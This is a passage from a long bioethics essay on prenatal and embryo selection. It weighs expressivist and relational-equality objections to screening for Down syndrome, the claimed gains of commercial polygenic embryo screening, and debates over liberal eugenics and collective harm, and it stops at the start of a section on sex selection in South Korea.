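Campbell and Stramondo, who sympathise with the objection, think its first premise is ambiguous. "Sending a message" might mean deliberate communication, but hardly anyone ends a pregnancy to tell other people something. Parents are thinking about their own lives and the child's.

It might instead mean that the choice is evidence of a person's attitudes, including unconscious ones. The usual reply is that people often have other reasons, such as fear of the cost, of the discrimination the child would face, or of what would happen to the child after their own deaths. Campbell and Stramondo accept this reply but point out that one could limit the objection to choices that do reveal contempt. They imagine a parent who ends a pregnancy because a child with Down syndrome would make it harder to fit in at the country club. They argue that even here the objection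 has the wrong target, because it criticises the parent for showing contempt rather than for having it. Showing it can even be useful, because disabled people then know whom to avoid or challenge.

On the third reading, the act itself has a social meaning whatever the person intends, as raising a middle finger does. Ending a pregnancy is not a conventional gesture, so any insulting meaning would have to come from association, for instance with the forced sterilisations of the eugenics movement. Campbell and Stramondo doubt that the association is strong enough, because most people know little about that history. They also note that many scholars answer the objection by pointing to innocent motives. That answer would not work if the act had a fixed insulting meaning, as a racial slur does, and we don't usually accept innocent motives as a defence of a slur.

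This argument depends on whose knowledge counts. Many disabled activists know the history of eugenics very well, and they say they receive the message. Its meaning is obvious to them, but a couple in a clinic may not see it.

### Harm and motive

Campbell and Stramondo propose two replacement arguments that do not depend on what an act "expresses". One is that there is a moral reason against an act of selection if disabled people or others are likely to see it as a sign of contempt and that perception is likely to hurt disabled people. The harm can be direct, such as a loss of self-worth, or it can come through other people who pick up the contemptuous attitude. This argument covers only cases where harm is likely.

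Sarah Zhang's article for The Atlantic describes a harm of this sort. Karl Emil, a Danish teenager with Down syndrome, saw the title of a documentary about the decline in Down syndrome births. The title means "Death to Down Syndrome". His face crumpled and he turned away. He was upset by a television producer's title summarizing many decisions, rather than by any particular woman's decision.

His reaction illustrates the main difficulty with the argument. Suppose 81 women in a country receive a prenatal diagnosis of Down syndrome in one year and 77 of them end the pregnancy, a termination rate of 95%. If one of the 77 had continued her pregnancy, the rate would have been 94%, and a person hurt by the first figure would be just as hurt by the second. Philosophers call this the inefficacy problem, in which many acts together do serious harm but each act alone seems to make no difference.

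Campbell and Stramondo offer several possible answers without choosing between them. One is to accept that there is no moral reason against so small a contribution. Another is that a single choice sometimes matters a great deal to one person. The writer Deborah Kent, blind since birth, described how her husband and parents celebrated when they discovered her baby could see. She said little, and the memory still hurt years later. A small chance of a large effect might also count, for instance if one family's story spread widely. Or it may be wrong to take part in a collective harm even if one's own part changes nothing.

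Kent's story supports the second answer only for people close to the choice. A stranger's abortion in another city is private, so Karl Emil would never hear of it. Any harm from most of these decisions seems to come from the published total and the public programme behind it, which is a reason to look at officials and journalists as well as parents.

The second replacement is about motive. If someone would select against a disability out of contempt for disabled people, they have a moral reason not to do it, even if nobody ever finds out. Campbell and Stramondo compare this with strangers who secretly photograph a person with dwarfism and laugh at the picture with their friends. The strangers wrong that person even if the person never learns of it. One objection is that a prejudiced parent might do a disabled child more harm than good. Campbell and Stramondo reply that prejudice often weakens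 when people have a disabled child, although it is hard to predict whether it will.

Applying this argument to real cases requires knowing people's motives. The bioethicist Chris Kaposy thinks bias is a common motive, but parents may not know how much of their fear comes from it. Campbell and Stramondo advise being cautious and giving the possibility of bias some extra weight.

### Whose interpretation counts

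Jayaram thinks it is too early to give up on the idea that selection sends a message. He starts with a test from the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who says a decision expresses a judgment only if nobody could be motivated to make it without holding the judgment, or if nobody could rationally make it without believing the judgment. Ending a pregnancy after a diagnosis meets neither condition. A woman may believe that people with Down syndrome have excellent lives and still want to end the pregnancy to protect her marriage from strain.

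Jayaram objects that by this test hardly any act sends a message. Someone who urges gay people to undergo conversion therapy could say that he sees nothing wrong with being gay and only wants to spare them discrimination. That motive is possible and not irrational, but most people would still say that his campaign sends gay people a demeaning message.

The sender's real motive does not determine the message either. The philosopher Jamie Lindemann Nelson gave the example of people who raise the Confederate flag over the South Carolina State House. They may feel only nostalgia, but the flag is an accepted symbol of slavery, and they are using it in the standard way. Ending a pregnancy, by contrast, has no accepted meaning as a statement about disabled people. Women do it for many reasons and usually without an audience. Campbell and Stramondo cite Nelson's work to support their conclusion that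 such choices have no disrespectful social meaning of their own.

Jayaram takes a different lesson from the flag. He thinks an act can send a message without a code if a "reasonable person" who knows how people like the sender have treated people like the target would see a harmful attitude as its most likely motive. The views of disabled people carry special weight, because a person with Down syndrome sees other people's decisions about the condition throughout their life, while a parent may make only one. But these views aren't decisive, since people who have often met discrimination may also see it where there is none.

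Underhill's test in the Crowter case falls between Jayaram's and Buchanan's. Like Jayaram's, it is objective and does not depend on how the claimants felt. But it requires the law to convey contempt unequivocally, which brings it close to Buchanan's, because a law with a plausible innocent purpose will seldom do so. Jayaram's test requires only that contempt be the best explanation for the law. Crowter might have had a better chance under that test, although a judge could still find that concern for pregnant women explains the law better.

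The idea of a reasonable person also helps in assessing a common defence of screening, that it targets a condition and not the people who have it. A flu vaccine doesn't insult people with flu, because nobody thinks of flu as part of who a person is. Many people do see Down syndrome that way, whether or not those who have it agree. Nelson similarly argued that if parents started screening out future bald men, living bald men might well complain, even if they had never thought of themselves as a group.

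### "Why pay more?"

According to Jayaram, the most convincing defence of parents is that raising a disabled child can take more money, time and effort. A couple who decide that they can't manage this have not judged anybody's life to be worthless. People also decide against having a child after losing a job or a partner, and no living child takes that as an insult.

He accepts this defence but finds another message in it, that people may decline to pay the higher cost of supporting a disabled person when a cheaper non-disabled alternative exists. He thinks this is nearly as harmful as saying that disabled lives are not worth living, because equal opportunity for disabled people depends on others rejecting this message. If one of two equally good job applicants needs special equipment, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires the employer to pay for reasonable adjustments, even though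 hiring the other applicant would be cheaper. A school with a limited budget faces a similar choice. If employers and schools always took the cheaper option, disabled people would have little chance of a job or a good education. And if disabled people come to believe that society prefers to save the money, they may hide their disability or not claim their rights.

Jayaram does not think that individual parents clearly send this message. A parent may think only that the extra demands are not worth taking on for a child who does not yet exist, which implies nothing about people who do. For some families, the demands are also more than anyone could fairly ask of them.

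He argues that the state is different because it has far more money and a long record that a reasonable person can examine. In the United States, his example, only 33% of disabled people of working age had a job, compared with 77% of others. Among college graduates the gap was wider, 30% against 77%. Two-thirds of schools had physical barriers for disabled people. Given this record, he says, the government's decision to allow screening and termination looks like one more refusal to pay. Allowing screening is a decision because the Food and Drug Administration claims the power to regulate genetic tests and chooses not to use it. Medicaid, the public insurance programme, often pays for the screening.

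The government might answer that it is only serving its citizens' interest in avoiding a heavy cost. Jayaram replies that the cost is heavy partly because the government has failed in its duty to provide equal opportunity, and that an institution cannot use its own failure to justify something else. It would be like a landlord who refuses to repair the heating and then offers to help the tenants move out because the flat is cold.

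This reply covers only burdens that the state could remove. Jayaram thinks the state has an innocent reason to allow screening for conditions so severe that no amount of support would make the burden bearable for many families. He puts cystic fibrosis in this category, with nearly $3,000 a month in health care for a severe case and two to three hours of treatment a day. He puts Down syndrome among the conditions whose burdens the state could remove, with average out-of-pocket expenses of $84 a month. The comparison is uneven because it sets the total cost of care for cystic fibrosis against only what families pay out of pocket for Down syndrome. It also leaves out the years of support that many adults with Down syndrome need, which parents often worry about most.

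Jayaram's argument about reproductive freedom also has a gap. He says the government can't claim to be respecting a right, because it asserts the power to regulate the tests. But a regulator that checks whether contraceptives are safe does not deny that people have a right to use them. In the British case, Parliament wanted to protect women from prosecution, a motive his argument does not rule out. He concludes only that there is a strong reason against allowing screening for less severe conditions, and that other reasons might outweigh it.

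Danish history contains clearer evidence for a cost message than Jayaram's American examples. The 1977 government committee compared the cost of testing with the cost of supporting the children whose births it would prevent, and Denmark used the result to set its age limit for testing. A reasonable person who knew this might still take that message from the programme today. But Denmark has since given up the aim of prevention, and it also spends a good deal on disabled people, which by his own standard weakens the message.

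That standard oddly implies that parents' choices reveal more about their attitudes in countries that treat disabled people better. If a state did equalise costs, parents could no longer give cost as their reason, and those who still ended pregnancies after a diagnosis would be more likely to convey that a disabled life is not worth living. Jayaram accepts this consequence.

### Equality as a relationship

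Another version of the objection starts from relational equality, the view that people are equals when they treat and regard one another as equals, and that a fair division of money or services is only part of this. On this view, a practice can be objectionable because it gives one group a lower status, even if everyone who takes part has good motives. This version of the objection does not need a sender or a precise message.

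Tongue makes an argument of this type about the Crowter case. She thinks the judges were right about the law, but she argues that section 1(1)(d) does disabled people a "recognitive harm", meaning the harm of stigma and stereotypes, which people can suffer even if they face no other inequality. The section makes disability a reason for a different rule, and it follows a long history of eugenic treatment of disabled people. A judge in Northern Ireland had earlier found it illogical to demand equal treatment for children with Down syndrome while permitting abortions that prevent their birth.

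Her remedy is to repeal the section and allow abortion after 24 weeks on broader grounds that don't mention disability. Women would keep their access, and the law would no longer single anyone out. People who oppose late abortion itself, including many of Crowter's supporters, would reject this. But the proposal separates two objections that the case combined, one to abortion after 24 weeks and one to a special rule for disability.

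The relational version is less vulnerable to arguments about motives, but its defenders have to show that the practice lowers people's place in society. If people with Down syndrome were gaining respect, schooling and work while fewer of them were born, the claim would be harder to defend.

### Has the standing of living people fallen?

Life has improved in many ways for people with Down syndrome. They live far longer than they did in the 1950s. Singh and Lieven put their life expectancy in Britain at 50 to 60 years, and Jayaram puts it at 65 in the United States, compared with 79 for people without a disability. Life expectancy partly reflects a group's standing, because it depends on whether doctors offer its members treatment. Crowter pointed out that when Parliament passed the Abortion Act in 1967, children with Down syndrome "were not even allowed to go to school". She later gained a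 vocational qualification. Parliament banned disability discrimination in 1995, five years after it made the change to abortion time limits that Crowter challenged.

Zhang found a similar contrast in Denmark, which has some of the lowest figures for Down syndrome births but fairly generous support for people with the condition. They are entitled to health care, education and even money for shoes that fit their wider feet. Two friends with Down syndrome, Morten and Peter, became popular television presenters. In the United States, where the recorded rate of Down syndrome births has risen, most disabled adults have no job. That figure covers all disabilities, so it is only a rough guide to the position of people with Down syndrome. Still, the two countries do not fit a simple rule that fewer births mean lower standing.

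Attitudes are harder to trace. In the Danish surveys from around 2015, most people welcomed the fall in births, and most thought a child with Down syndrome would not have a worthy life, which is a judgment about lives and not only about births. Neither survey has a counterpart from before 2004, when Denmark began offering screening to everyone, so they can't show whether attitudes changed. According to Jayaram, significant numbers of Americans think people with Down syndrome should go to separate schools or workplaces.

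Families' experience of maternity care offers the most direct evidence that selection affects how others treat them. Lea-Wilson's account is one example, and some of the British mothers whom Rutter and colleagues surveyed also felt pressure from staff to end the pregnancy. But this pressure comes before birth, so it is weaker evidence of how a school or an employer will treat the child later.

Campbell and Stramondo cite a good deal of research showing that stigma can damage disabled people's health and self-esteem, and make them avoid services for fear of being labeled. This supports the claim that stigma causes harm, but the claim that more selection causes more stigma rests mostly on testimony such as Crowter's. Her testimony is good evidence of how the law makes her feel, but it can't show whether employers or teachers think less of people with Down syndrome because of it. Low regard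 for disabled people could also cause both high termination rates and poor treatment, so the two would occur together even if neither affected the other. Underhill's distinction between reflecting a prejudice and causing it applies here too.

Comparing Denmark and Norway could help test the effect of selection. The countries have similar welfare states, but births with Down syndrome fell steeply in Denmark after 2004 and stayed level in Norway. If selection lowers the standing of people with Down syndrome, then schooling, services and attitudes should have developed less well in Denmark over the following years, allowing for other differences between the countries. Conditions have improved so far, but this does not settle the question, because they might have improved even more without screening.

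It may also be too soon to see the full effect. The first Danes born after the national offer began are now in their early twenties, and most Danes with Down syndrome are older. About 30 children with Down syndrome are born in Denmark each year, so each of the 98 municipalities, which run the schools, has an average of one every three years. That child may get more individual attention than earlier generations did, or may be the only child with Down syndrome that any local teacher has met.

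## Embryo selection for sale and the critique of liberal eugenics

Some parents now choose among embryos before a pregnancy begins. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos in a laboratory, and a doctor transfers one to the womb. Clinics have tested embryos for extra chromosomes and single-gene diseases for decades. A handful of companies now also offer polygenic embryo screening, which ranks embryos by polygenic score, a sum of many small genetic effects that predicts a disease or a trait such as height. The company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen this way in 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a favourable review whose author declares a conflict of interest over a rival company, Herasight.

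Orchid Health charges $2,500 per embryo, or $12,500 for five, and predicts only health risks. Herasight also predicts height, body mass index, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics adds eye colour, hair colour, baldness, acne and left-handedness, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). Nucleus launched its embryo service at $5,999, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. NPR put the cost of screening across the industry at up to $50,000. Parents also pay for IVF, which Astral Codex Ten estimates at about $15,000 a cycle in the United States.

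Few people have used these services so far. In May 2026 the companies told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens, possibly hundreds, of babies had been born as a result. One client, a tax accountant with type 1 diabetes, wanted to spare a child the constant worry about blood sugar. Another mainly wanted to lower the risk of Alzheimer's disease but also hoped for a child who was "a little bit smarter". Use could grow quickly, since Nucleus Genomics (2026) announced a joint venture in March 2026 with Indira IVF, the largest IVF provider in India.

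### The best of five embryos

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, worked out how much parents can expect to gain by picking the embryo with the highest score. Their model comes down to one line:

expected gain = e × s × r ÷ √2

Here s is the standard deviation of the trait, a measure of how widely people differ, which for IQ is 15 points. The correlation between score and trait is r, and r² is the share of the differences between people that the score explains. The letter e is how many standard deviations above the average the best of several random draws typically lies, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The formula divides by √2 because embryos from one couple are siblings, whose scores vary less than those of strangers.

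The polygenic score for IQ that Karavani and colleagues tested explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ, so its correlation with IQ (r) is about 0.21. The standard deviation of such a score is 15 × 0.21, or about 3.1 IQ points, across the population and 2.2 points among embryos from the same couple. Multiplying 2.2 by 1.16 gives an expected gain of about 2.6 points, close to the 2.5 they found in simulations.

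For a couple of average intelligence, the selected child would have an expected IQ of 102.6, with a 95% chance of being between 74 and 131. Without selection, the range would be 71 to 129. Selection raises the chance of an above-average IQ from 50% to 57%. Height is easier to predict than IQ, but Karavani and colleagues looked at 28 large families with adult children and found that the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

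Picking from 1,000 embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain of picking from ten. Better scores help more, and the companies say they have them. Astral Codex Ten reports that Herasight estimates a gain of six IQ points from choosing among five embryos. By the formula above, that requires a score explaining about 24% of the differences between people, more than five times the 2019 figure. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported that a Nucleus model projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the lowest and highest embryos, the gain over an average embryo is about half as large.

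A geneticist's critique, The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, gives a lower maximum gain. It uses a large sibling study's estimate that common genetic variants explain at most 14% of IQ differences within families. Choosing among ten embryos with a perfect genetic score based on those variants would gain six points, and by the same arithmetic, choosing among five would gain fewer than five. Part of the disagreement is about measurement error. Large genetic studies often use short IQ tests, whose random error makes any predictor look weaker than it is, so correcting for the error raises the estimate. The critique adds that one person's results on two tests a month apart differ by eight points on average. That comparison is a little unfair, because test error averages out over many children and a real gain would not.

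Whoever is right, embryo selection currently has only a tiny effect on the population. Between 2% and 3% of American babies are born through IVF. If all their parents selected embryos for IQ and the babies gained 2.6 points, the national average would rise by less than a tenth of a point.

### Large percentages and small risks

The companies mostly advertise protection against disease. In a press release, *Genomics Goes Public* (2025), Nucleus Genomics promises that couples with five embryos can reduce the risk of common diseases such as Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancers by more than 50%. Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026), in *PEStimate*, built an independent calculator to check such claims. In their model, everyone has a liability to a disease, made up of genes and other influences, and people whose liability is above a threshold become ill. The calculator estimates how often the chosen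 embryo would exceed that threshold. Three of their examples show how much the estimate depends on the family.

| Family | Disease | Risk without screening | Risk with screening | Families screened per case avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parent has the disease; four embryos on average | Schizophrenia | 7.95% | 6.43% | 66 |
| One child has the disease, both parents have high genetic risk; five embryos | Type 1 diabetes | 4.45% | 2.24% | 45 |
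| No known family history; embryos in the top tenth of risk excluded | Coronary artery disease | 8.3% | 7.91% | 256 |

Only the diabetes example comes near 50%, and it describes an unusual family. Klausner and colleagues also found that earlier models had overestimated the benefit by assuming that every transferred embryo would be born. In their examples, only half are. If the embryo with the lowest risk doesn't implant, the parents have to use the one with the next-lowest risk. Genomic Prediction's calculator was also flawed because it compared unrelated people, who differ more than siblings do.

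A large relative reduction in risk can also come from a small change in the person. The Infinitesimal gives the example of obesity, defined as a body mass index above 40. Choosing the best of ten embryos lowers the expected index by only about one point, but it cuts the risk of obesity by almost 45%, because many people move from just above the threshold to just below it. A person who goes from 41 to 40 still has nearly all the same health problems. Cancer has a real threshold, since a person either has a malignant tumour or does not. For schizophrenia, which may lie on a spectrum of severity, the benefit could be milder symptoms rather than no illness.

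In *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) in Hunan, China, tested the method on the records of 1,722 embryos from couples who were already having them tested for single-gene diseases. They did not use it to treat anyone. Selecting by breast cancer score instead of by the embryo's appearance would have lowered the chosen embryo's rank by 10 to 12 places out of 100. Only 55% of the treatment cycles produced three or more usable embryos. The researchers do not support routine use.

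Accuracy also depends on ancestry, since most of the genetic data come from people of European descent. Herasight reports that selecting among five embryos cuts the risk of diabetes by 47% for a European family and 29% for an African one. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that the scores are "not yet ready for prime time". The companies say they have carefully validated them. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that the technology has divided scientists.

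### The defence of parental choice

Better scores would resolve many of these doubts but not the moral question. Eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who is born, has a terrible history. In the twentieth century, American doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under state laws, many of them poor or living in institutions. Nazi Germany sterilised some 400,000 and went on to murder disabled people.

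The philosopher Nicholas Agar named the modern alternative in a 1998 article, "Liberal Eugenics", and defended it at length in a 2004 book. Under liberal eugenics, parents freely choose their children's traits, and the state stays neutral about which traits they choose. The old eugenicists used the law to impose one idea of a good citizen. In Agar's version, parents follow their own ideas, for the sake of a particular child rather than a nation or race, and nobody can force them to take part. He defends this by comparing it to upbringing. Parents may hire a music teacher to make a child more musical. If genes and environment both shape the trait, Agar argues, it is hard to see why parents may use one and not the other. By the same comparison, parents may not select traits that would close off most of the lives the child might want, because they may not raise a child that way either.

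Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler were less confident that free choice is enough. In *From Chance to Choice* (2000), they wrote that coercion was a large part of what was wrong with the old eugenics, but they thought its deepest fault was injustice, because the people judged unfit bore the burdens while others were supposed to enjoy the benefits. A free market could repeat that injustice without forcing anyone. They therefore argued that the state has a duty to keep genetic services from deepening inequality, which makes their version of liberal eugenics less neutral than Agar's.

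Julian Savulescu argued that parents should select, not just that they may. His principle of procreative beneficence, from a 2001 article, holds that parents should choose, of the children they could have, the one who can be expected to have the best life, given the available information. He applied it to intelligence as well as disease, and thought the law should allow such selection even if it increases social inequality. "Should" here means that parents have a good moral reason, which other reasons can outweigh. Others may try to persuade them but may not force them. The principle does not commit Savulescu to endorsing the products now on sale, and in 2022 he co-authored an article that called polygenic embryo selection "not ready for prime time".

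All these defences rely on the difference between force and choice. Thomas and Rothman (2016), in *Keeping the Backdoor to Eugenics Ajar?*, doubt that this difference is decisive, because they define eugenics as promoting the birth of people with desired attributes and not of others. On that definition, force is one method among several. They still reject the comparison with Nazi Germany as unhelpful and offensive to pregnant women. They adopt the sociologist Tom Shakespeare's distinction between historical eugenics, which worked on populations, and contemporary eugenics, which works through individuals and families.

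### Objections to choosing at all

Jürgen Habermas objects to the individual choice itself. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argued that people can see themselves as authors of their own lives, and as their parents' equals, only if nobody else designed them. A grown child can reject a parent's ambitions but not a genome the parent chose to further those ambitions. His main concern was genetic engineering, but he was also wary of embryo selection.

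The natural reply is that nobody chooses their own genes. A child born without selection gets them by chance and is no more their author than a selected child is. The reply is stronger for embryo selection than for engineering, because parents who choose one of five embryos have not written any of the five genomes. And an expected gain of 2.6 IQ points is hardly a design for the child to discover. But the parents' expectations may still burden the child. The bioethicist James Tabery told NPR that parents who have paid for a clever child may be disappointed by poor school results and blame the child. Genetic scores that predict intelligence weakly make that disappointment more likely.

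Michael Sandel objects to the parents' attitude, regardless of how the child later feels. *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) contrasts the wish to master the mystery of birth with an openness to children as they come. Sandel also argues that parents will face pressure once they can choose, because other people will hold them responsible for a disability that used to count as bad luck. He worries that these choices together would make healthy and successful people less willing to share their good fortune, since he thinks people share it more willingly when they see it as luck.

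The philosopher Frances Kamm answered that a parent can select an embryo because health and intelligence are good for a child, without wanting mastery, and that even a parent with a bad motive might be acting permissibly. Her answer addresses the individual choice better than the pressure to test. Parents who love whatever child they get may still have to explain to relatives, or to an insurer, why they didn't have the test.

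### Choices under pressure

Philip Kitcher worried most about that kind of pressure. In *The Lives to Come* (1996) he argued that once people can test for genetic traits, some form of eugenics is unavoidable, because even leaving everything to parents is a policy, which he called laissez-faire eugenics. He feared that parents would act on prejudices they did not share. If a test existed, a couple who have nothing against gay people might avoid having a gay child because the child would be miserable in their town. Couples trying to spare their children suffering would together bring about what bigots wanted.

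Taking the test away would not help the couple, who would still live in the same town and would know less. Kitcher accepted this and proposed changing the conditions through equal access to tests, respect for differences and public support for every child who is born. A defender of liberal eugenics could agree to all of this. The two disagree about what to do now, when the tests are already for sale but the support is not yet available.

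Knight and Miller (2021), in *Prenatal Genetic Screening, Epistemic Justice, and Reproductive Autonomy*, trace some of the pressure to the consultation. Doctors often give women outdated or slanted information about Down syndrome and discount what parents of children with the condition say about their lives. Knight and Miller call this an injustice both to these families and to the pregnant women, who decide without hearing from them. Parents who screen embryos have a different problem, because much of their information comes from the seller. One seller, Nucleus, has advertised across New York, and its founder says the company helps people "have their best babies".

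The sociologist Troy Duster warned in *Backdoor to Eugenics* (1990) that eugenics would return through screening programmes and treatments, each with a sensible medical purpose, rather than through laws with a eugenic aim. He criticised their combined result and the institutions that steer it. In the early 1970s several American states required Black citizens to be tested for the sickle-cell trait, which is harmless in most carriers. Some employers and insurers then turned healthy carriers away. Officials had chosen which group to test, and its members had little say, though the officials had not set out to harm them.

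The best counterexample is the screening for Tay–Sachs disease that Jewish communities in North America organised for themselves in the same decade. The disease kills most affected children by the age of five. Births of children with it fell by more than 90%, and few people in those communities regard this as a wrong. A steep fall in births is therefore not objectionable in itself. The severity of the condition matters, and so does whether the people most affected control the programme.

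Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, a bioethicist and disability scholar, calls market selection "velvet eugenics". The term alludes to the Velvet Revolution, the peaceful overthrow of communism in Czechoslovakia, and also suggests a luxury product. In her view, a market in healthy and promising embryos encourages parents to remove disability from the world gently, one purchase at a time, and leads them to see children as goods of higher or lower quality. She also argues that disability is worth conserving because disabled people contribute ways of living and knowing that a society would lose without them.

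But parents can reasonably say that it's not their child's job to provide this benefit, especially if the condition is painful. James Toomey, then a law student, makes a related point in the Hastings Center essay *Is Noninvasive Prenatal Genetic Testing Eugenic?* Critics say that prenatal tests put pressure on women to end pregnancies. Toomey replies that this criticism puts pressure on women to continue them, and recruits women to serve somebody else's idea of which people should exist. This is a good argument against blaming individual women, but it has less force against critics who want to regulate companies or pay for better support, because neither measure requires anything of pregnant women.

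### If everyone chose "the best"

In "A Not-So-New Eugenics" (2011), Robert Sparrow argued that Savulescu's principle, a duty to have the best child, leads back towards the old eugenics because it leaves less room for variety than its defenders claim. If one kind of life is expected to go better than another, all parents have a reason to choose the same kind. Women live longer than men, so the principle might imply that everyone should have girls. In a racist society, children with lighter skin can expect better lives, so it seems to imply that parents should select for lighter skin. No official would have to order these choices. Sparrow objects to their total result, but he derives his objection from a rule addressed to each parent.

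Savulescu can say that his principle gives only one reason among others. Parents also have reasons not to reinforce racism, and a good life depends on more than lifespan. He would rather change a racist society than select children to suit it. These replies let the principle avoid its worst conclusions. But if parents have to weigh how their choice affects society, their duty is no longer only about the child's expected life, and someone has to decide how much the combined effect of many parents' choices should count.

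This objection does not apply to Agar's version, which does not tell parents what to choose. Its practical problem is that parents with different values may still want many of the same things. The traits the companies offer are a rough guide to demand, and most have an obvious preferred direction, such as less disease, a longer life or a higher IQ.

### When abstaining becomes costly

Competition pushes parents the same way even if they would prefer not to select. Suppose a university admits the tenth of applicants with the highest ability, and that selecting an embryo adds 2.5 IQ points on average. A couple with an average chance of having a child who gets in then face these odds:

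| | No other parents select | All other parents select |
|---|---|---|
| This couple don't select | 10% | 7% |
| This couple select | 13% | 10% |

The couple's child has a better chance if they select, whatever the others do. But if everyone selects, each child's chance is back at 10%, after each family has paid for IVF and screening and the woman has gone through weeks of hormone treatment and two minor operations. If one couple then abstains, their child's chance falls to 7%. The gap is wider with Herasight's six points. A couple who select alone raise their child's chance to 19%, and a couple who abstain alone see it fall to 5%. The pressure to select grows as more families do it, because each one slightly lowers the chances of children whose parents abstain. Firms that adopt a cheaper technology put similar pressure on their rivals.

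Derek Parfit described the structure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his Parent's Dilemma, each parent does what is best for their own children, and all the children end up worse off than if no parent had done so. This can happen even if no parent is selfish, because love for one's own child is enough to cause it.

The argument applies fully only to positional goods, whose value depends on having more than other people. Extra height is largely positional. Protection from diabetes isn't, because a child gains just as much from it when other children have it too. Intelligence is partly positional because it helps people get ahead of one another, but it also helps them cure diseases, which benefits everyone. So there is some reason for the law to treat health and height differently, although a company that has sequenced an embryo to predict one can easily predict the other.

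Sparrow has pointed out another problem. If the technology keeps improving, children selected this year will be out of date, like old phones, when those selected ten years later enter the job market. Parents would therefore be buying only a temporary advantage.

Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accuses companies such as Herasight of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Astral Codex Ten supports the technology but concedes that it could be a heavy burden if couples who don't need IVF felt obliged to have it to keep up. It expects prices to fall and suggests that governments could pay. Public funding would make access fairer, but it would also put pressure on families who can now abstain without much disadvantage because hardly anyone they know can afford to select. The pressure is probably slight for now, because few babies have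 been born after embryo selection and their parents gained little.

### Can permissible choices add up to a wrong?

Most of these critics accept that an ordinary couple does nothing wrong by choosing the embryo with the lowest risk of diabetes. They object to what happens when many couples do it. But if no single choice is wrong, it is hard to identify where the wrong occurs.

Parfit's most famous case of this puzzle has a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that slightly raises every victim's pain. Once all have pressed, the victims are in agony, but no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that none of the torturers acted wrongly. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone harms nobody. He added the condition that the people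 involved must know that enough others are doing the same.

One important difference is that parents are trying to protect a child, while the torturers have no good reason to press the button. It's also harder to say who the victims of selection are. A selected child can't complain of being selected, according to another of Parfit's arguments, the non-identity problem, because otherwise someone else would have been born. The embryos that parents pass over are not people on most liberal views, though opponents of IVF and abortion disagree. The other possible victims are people already alive or born later without selection, such as patients with a condition that has become rare, or the children of parents who abstained. They could suffer from the combined effect of many parents' choices, and also from the message that selection sends.

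Shelly Kagan offered a different solution in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011). He argued that when a series of acts causes harm, some of those acts must make a difference, and that people who don't know which ones do have to count the risk that theirs is among them. A small chance of a large harm can be as bad, in expectation, as a certain small harm.

His solution gives an answer for embryo selection if we assume some numbers. Suppose that, for some rare disease, one specialist clinic closes each time the number of patients falls by 50, and each closure leaves 50 remaining patients without care nearby. Removing one patient then has a 1 in 50 chance of closing a clinic that 50 people need, so the expected harm is that one person loses nearby care. A couple who lower their child's risk by 2.2 percentage points, as in the diabetes example, prevent 0.022 cases of serious illness on average and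 cause 0.022 people to lose nearby care. Since the illness is worse than a longer journey to the doctor, their choice is easy to defend.

When about 2,300 couples select embryos, 50 fewer people are ill, but 50 patients lose their clinic. Every couple's choice is permissible, and the outcome may even be better overall. The 50 patients can still object, because the choices that benefit other families leave them worse off and nobody makes up for their loss. The failure is in not keeping the clinic open, so permissible choices can add up to an objectionable result without any mistake in the individual reasoning.

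Julia Nefsky has argued against Kagan that there may be no such triggering acts. Pain can be vague enough that no single press of a button ever makes it worse, so there is no risk to include in the calculation. The same may be true of respect for disabled people, which hardly changes with any identifiable birth. If she is right, the calculation works for clinics and schools, which close on a particular date, but not for slow changes in attitude. Addressing those changes still requires something like Parfit's appeal to sets of acts, and that appeal has to explain why parents should set aside good reasons because of a change that no single parent can affect.

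### Who is responsible for the total

Thomas and Rothman say they do not blame pregnant women, doctors or any other group. They attribute the present situation to historical developments, including the growth of genetics and the exclusion of disabled people. This is generous, but it excuses too many people, because some of those developments were decisions by particular officials. In 2004, for example, the Danish health authority told every county to offer screening.

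The political philosopher Iris Marion Young proposed a more useful rule for harms that arise from many acceptable acts. She distinguished blame for the past from responsibility for changing things, and held that this responsibility should depend on how much power people have over the process and how much they gain from it. By this rule, a couple with five embryos have very little responsibility. A company that decides which traits to offer has more, because it sees the requests of all its clients and earns money from each. It could refuse to predict height, as Orchid does. But it may lose customers if its competitors don't refuse, so a rule for the whole industry would have to come from the state.

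The United States has no such rule. A commentary in Live Science (2026) warned that, without robust regulation, screening for conditions such as schizophrenia could lead to selection for intelligence, athleticism or skin tone. As Kitcher saw, government inaction is not neutral in its effects, because it leaves the choice of traits to whoever can sell them.

Governments that get involved may have financial motives. Arguing for public funding, Astral Codex Ten says that a state could save hundreds of thousands of dollars on later health care, and concludes, "The government should be begging people to select embryos." The Danish committee of 1977 made the same kind of calculation for prenatal tests. Liberal eugenics depends on the state being neutral about which children are born, but a state that pays for both the screening and the care has a financial reason to favor some births over others.

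## The shortage of girls in South Korea and its reversal

Sex selection prevented the births of many girls in South Korea. In 1990, 116.5 boys were born there for every 100 girls. Without selection, about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, and most countries fall between 103 and 107, according to the Pew Research Center. South Korea's ratio returned to that range in 2007 and has stayed there.

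### Why selection began in the 1980s

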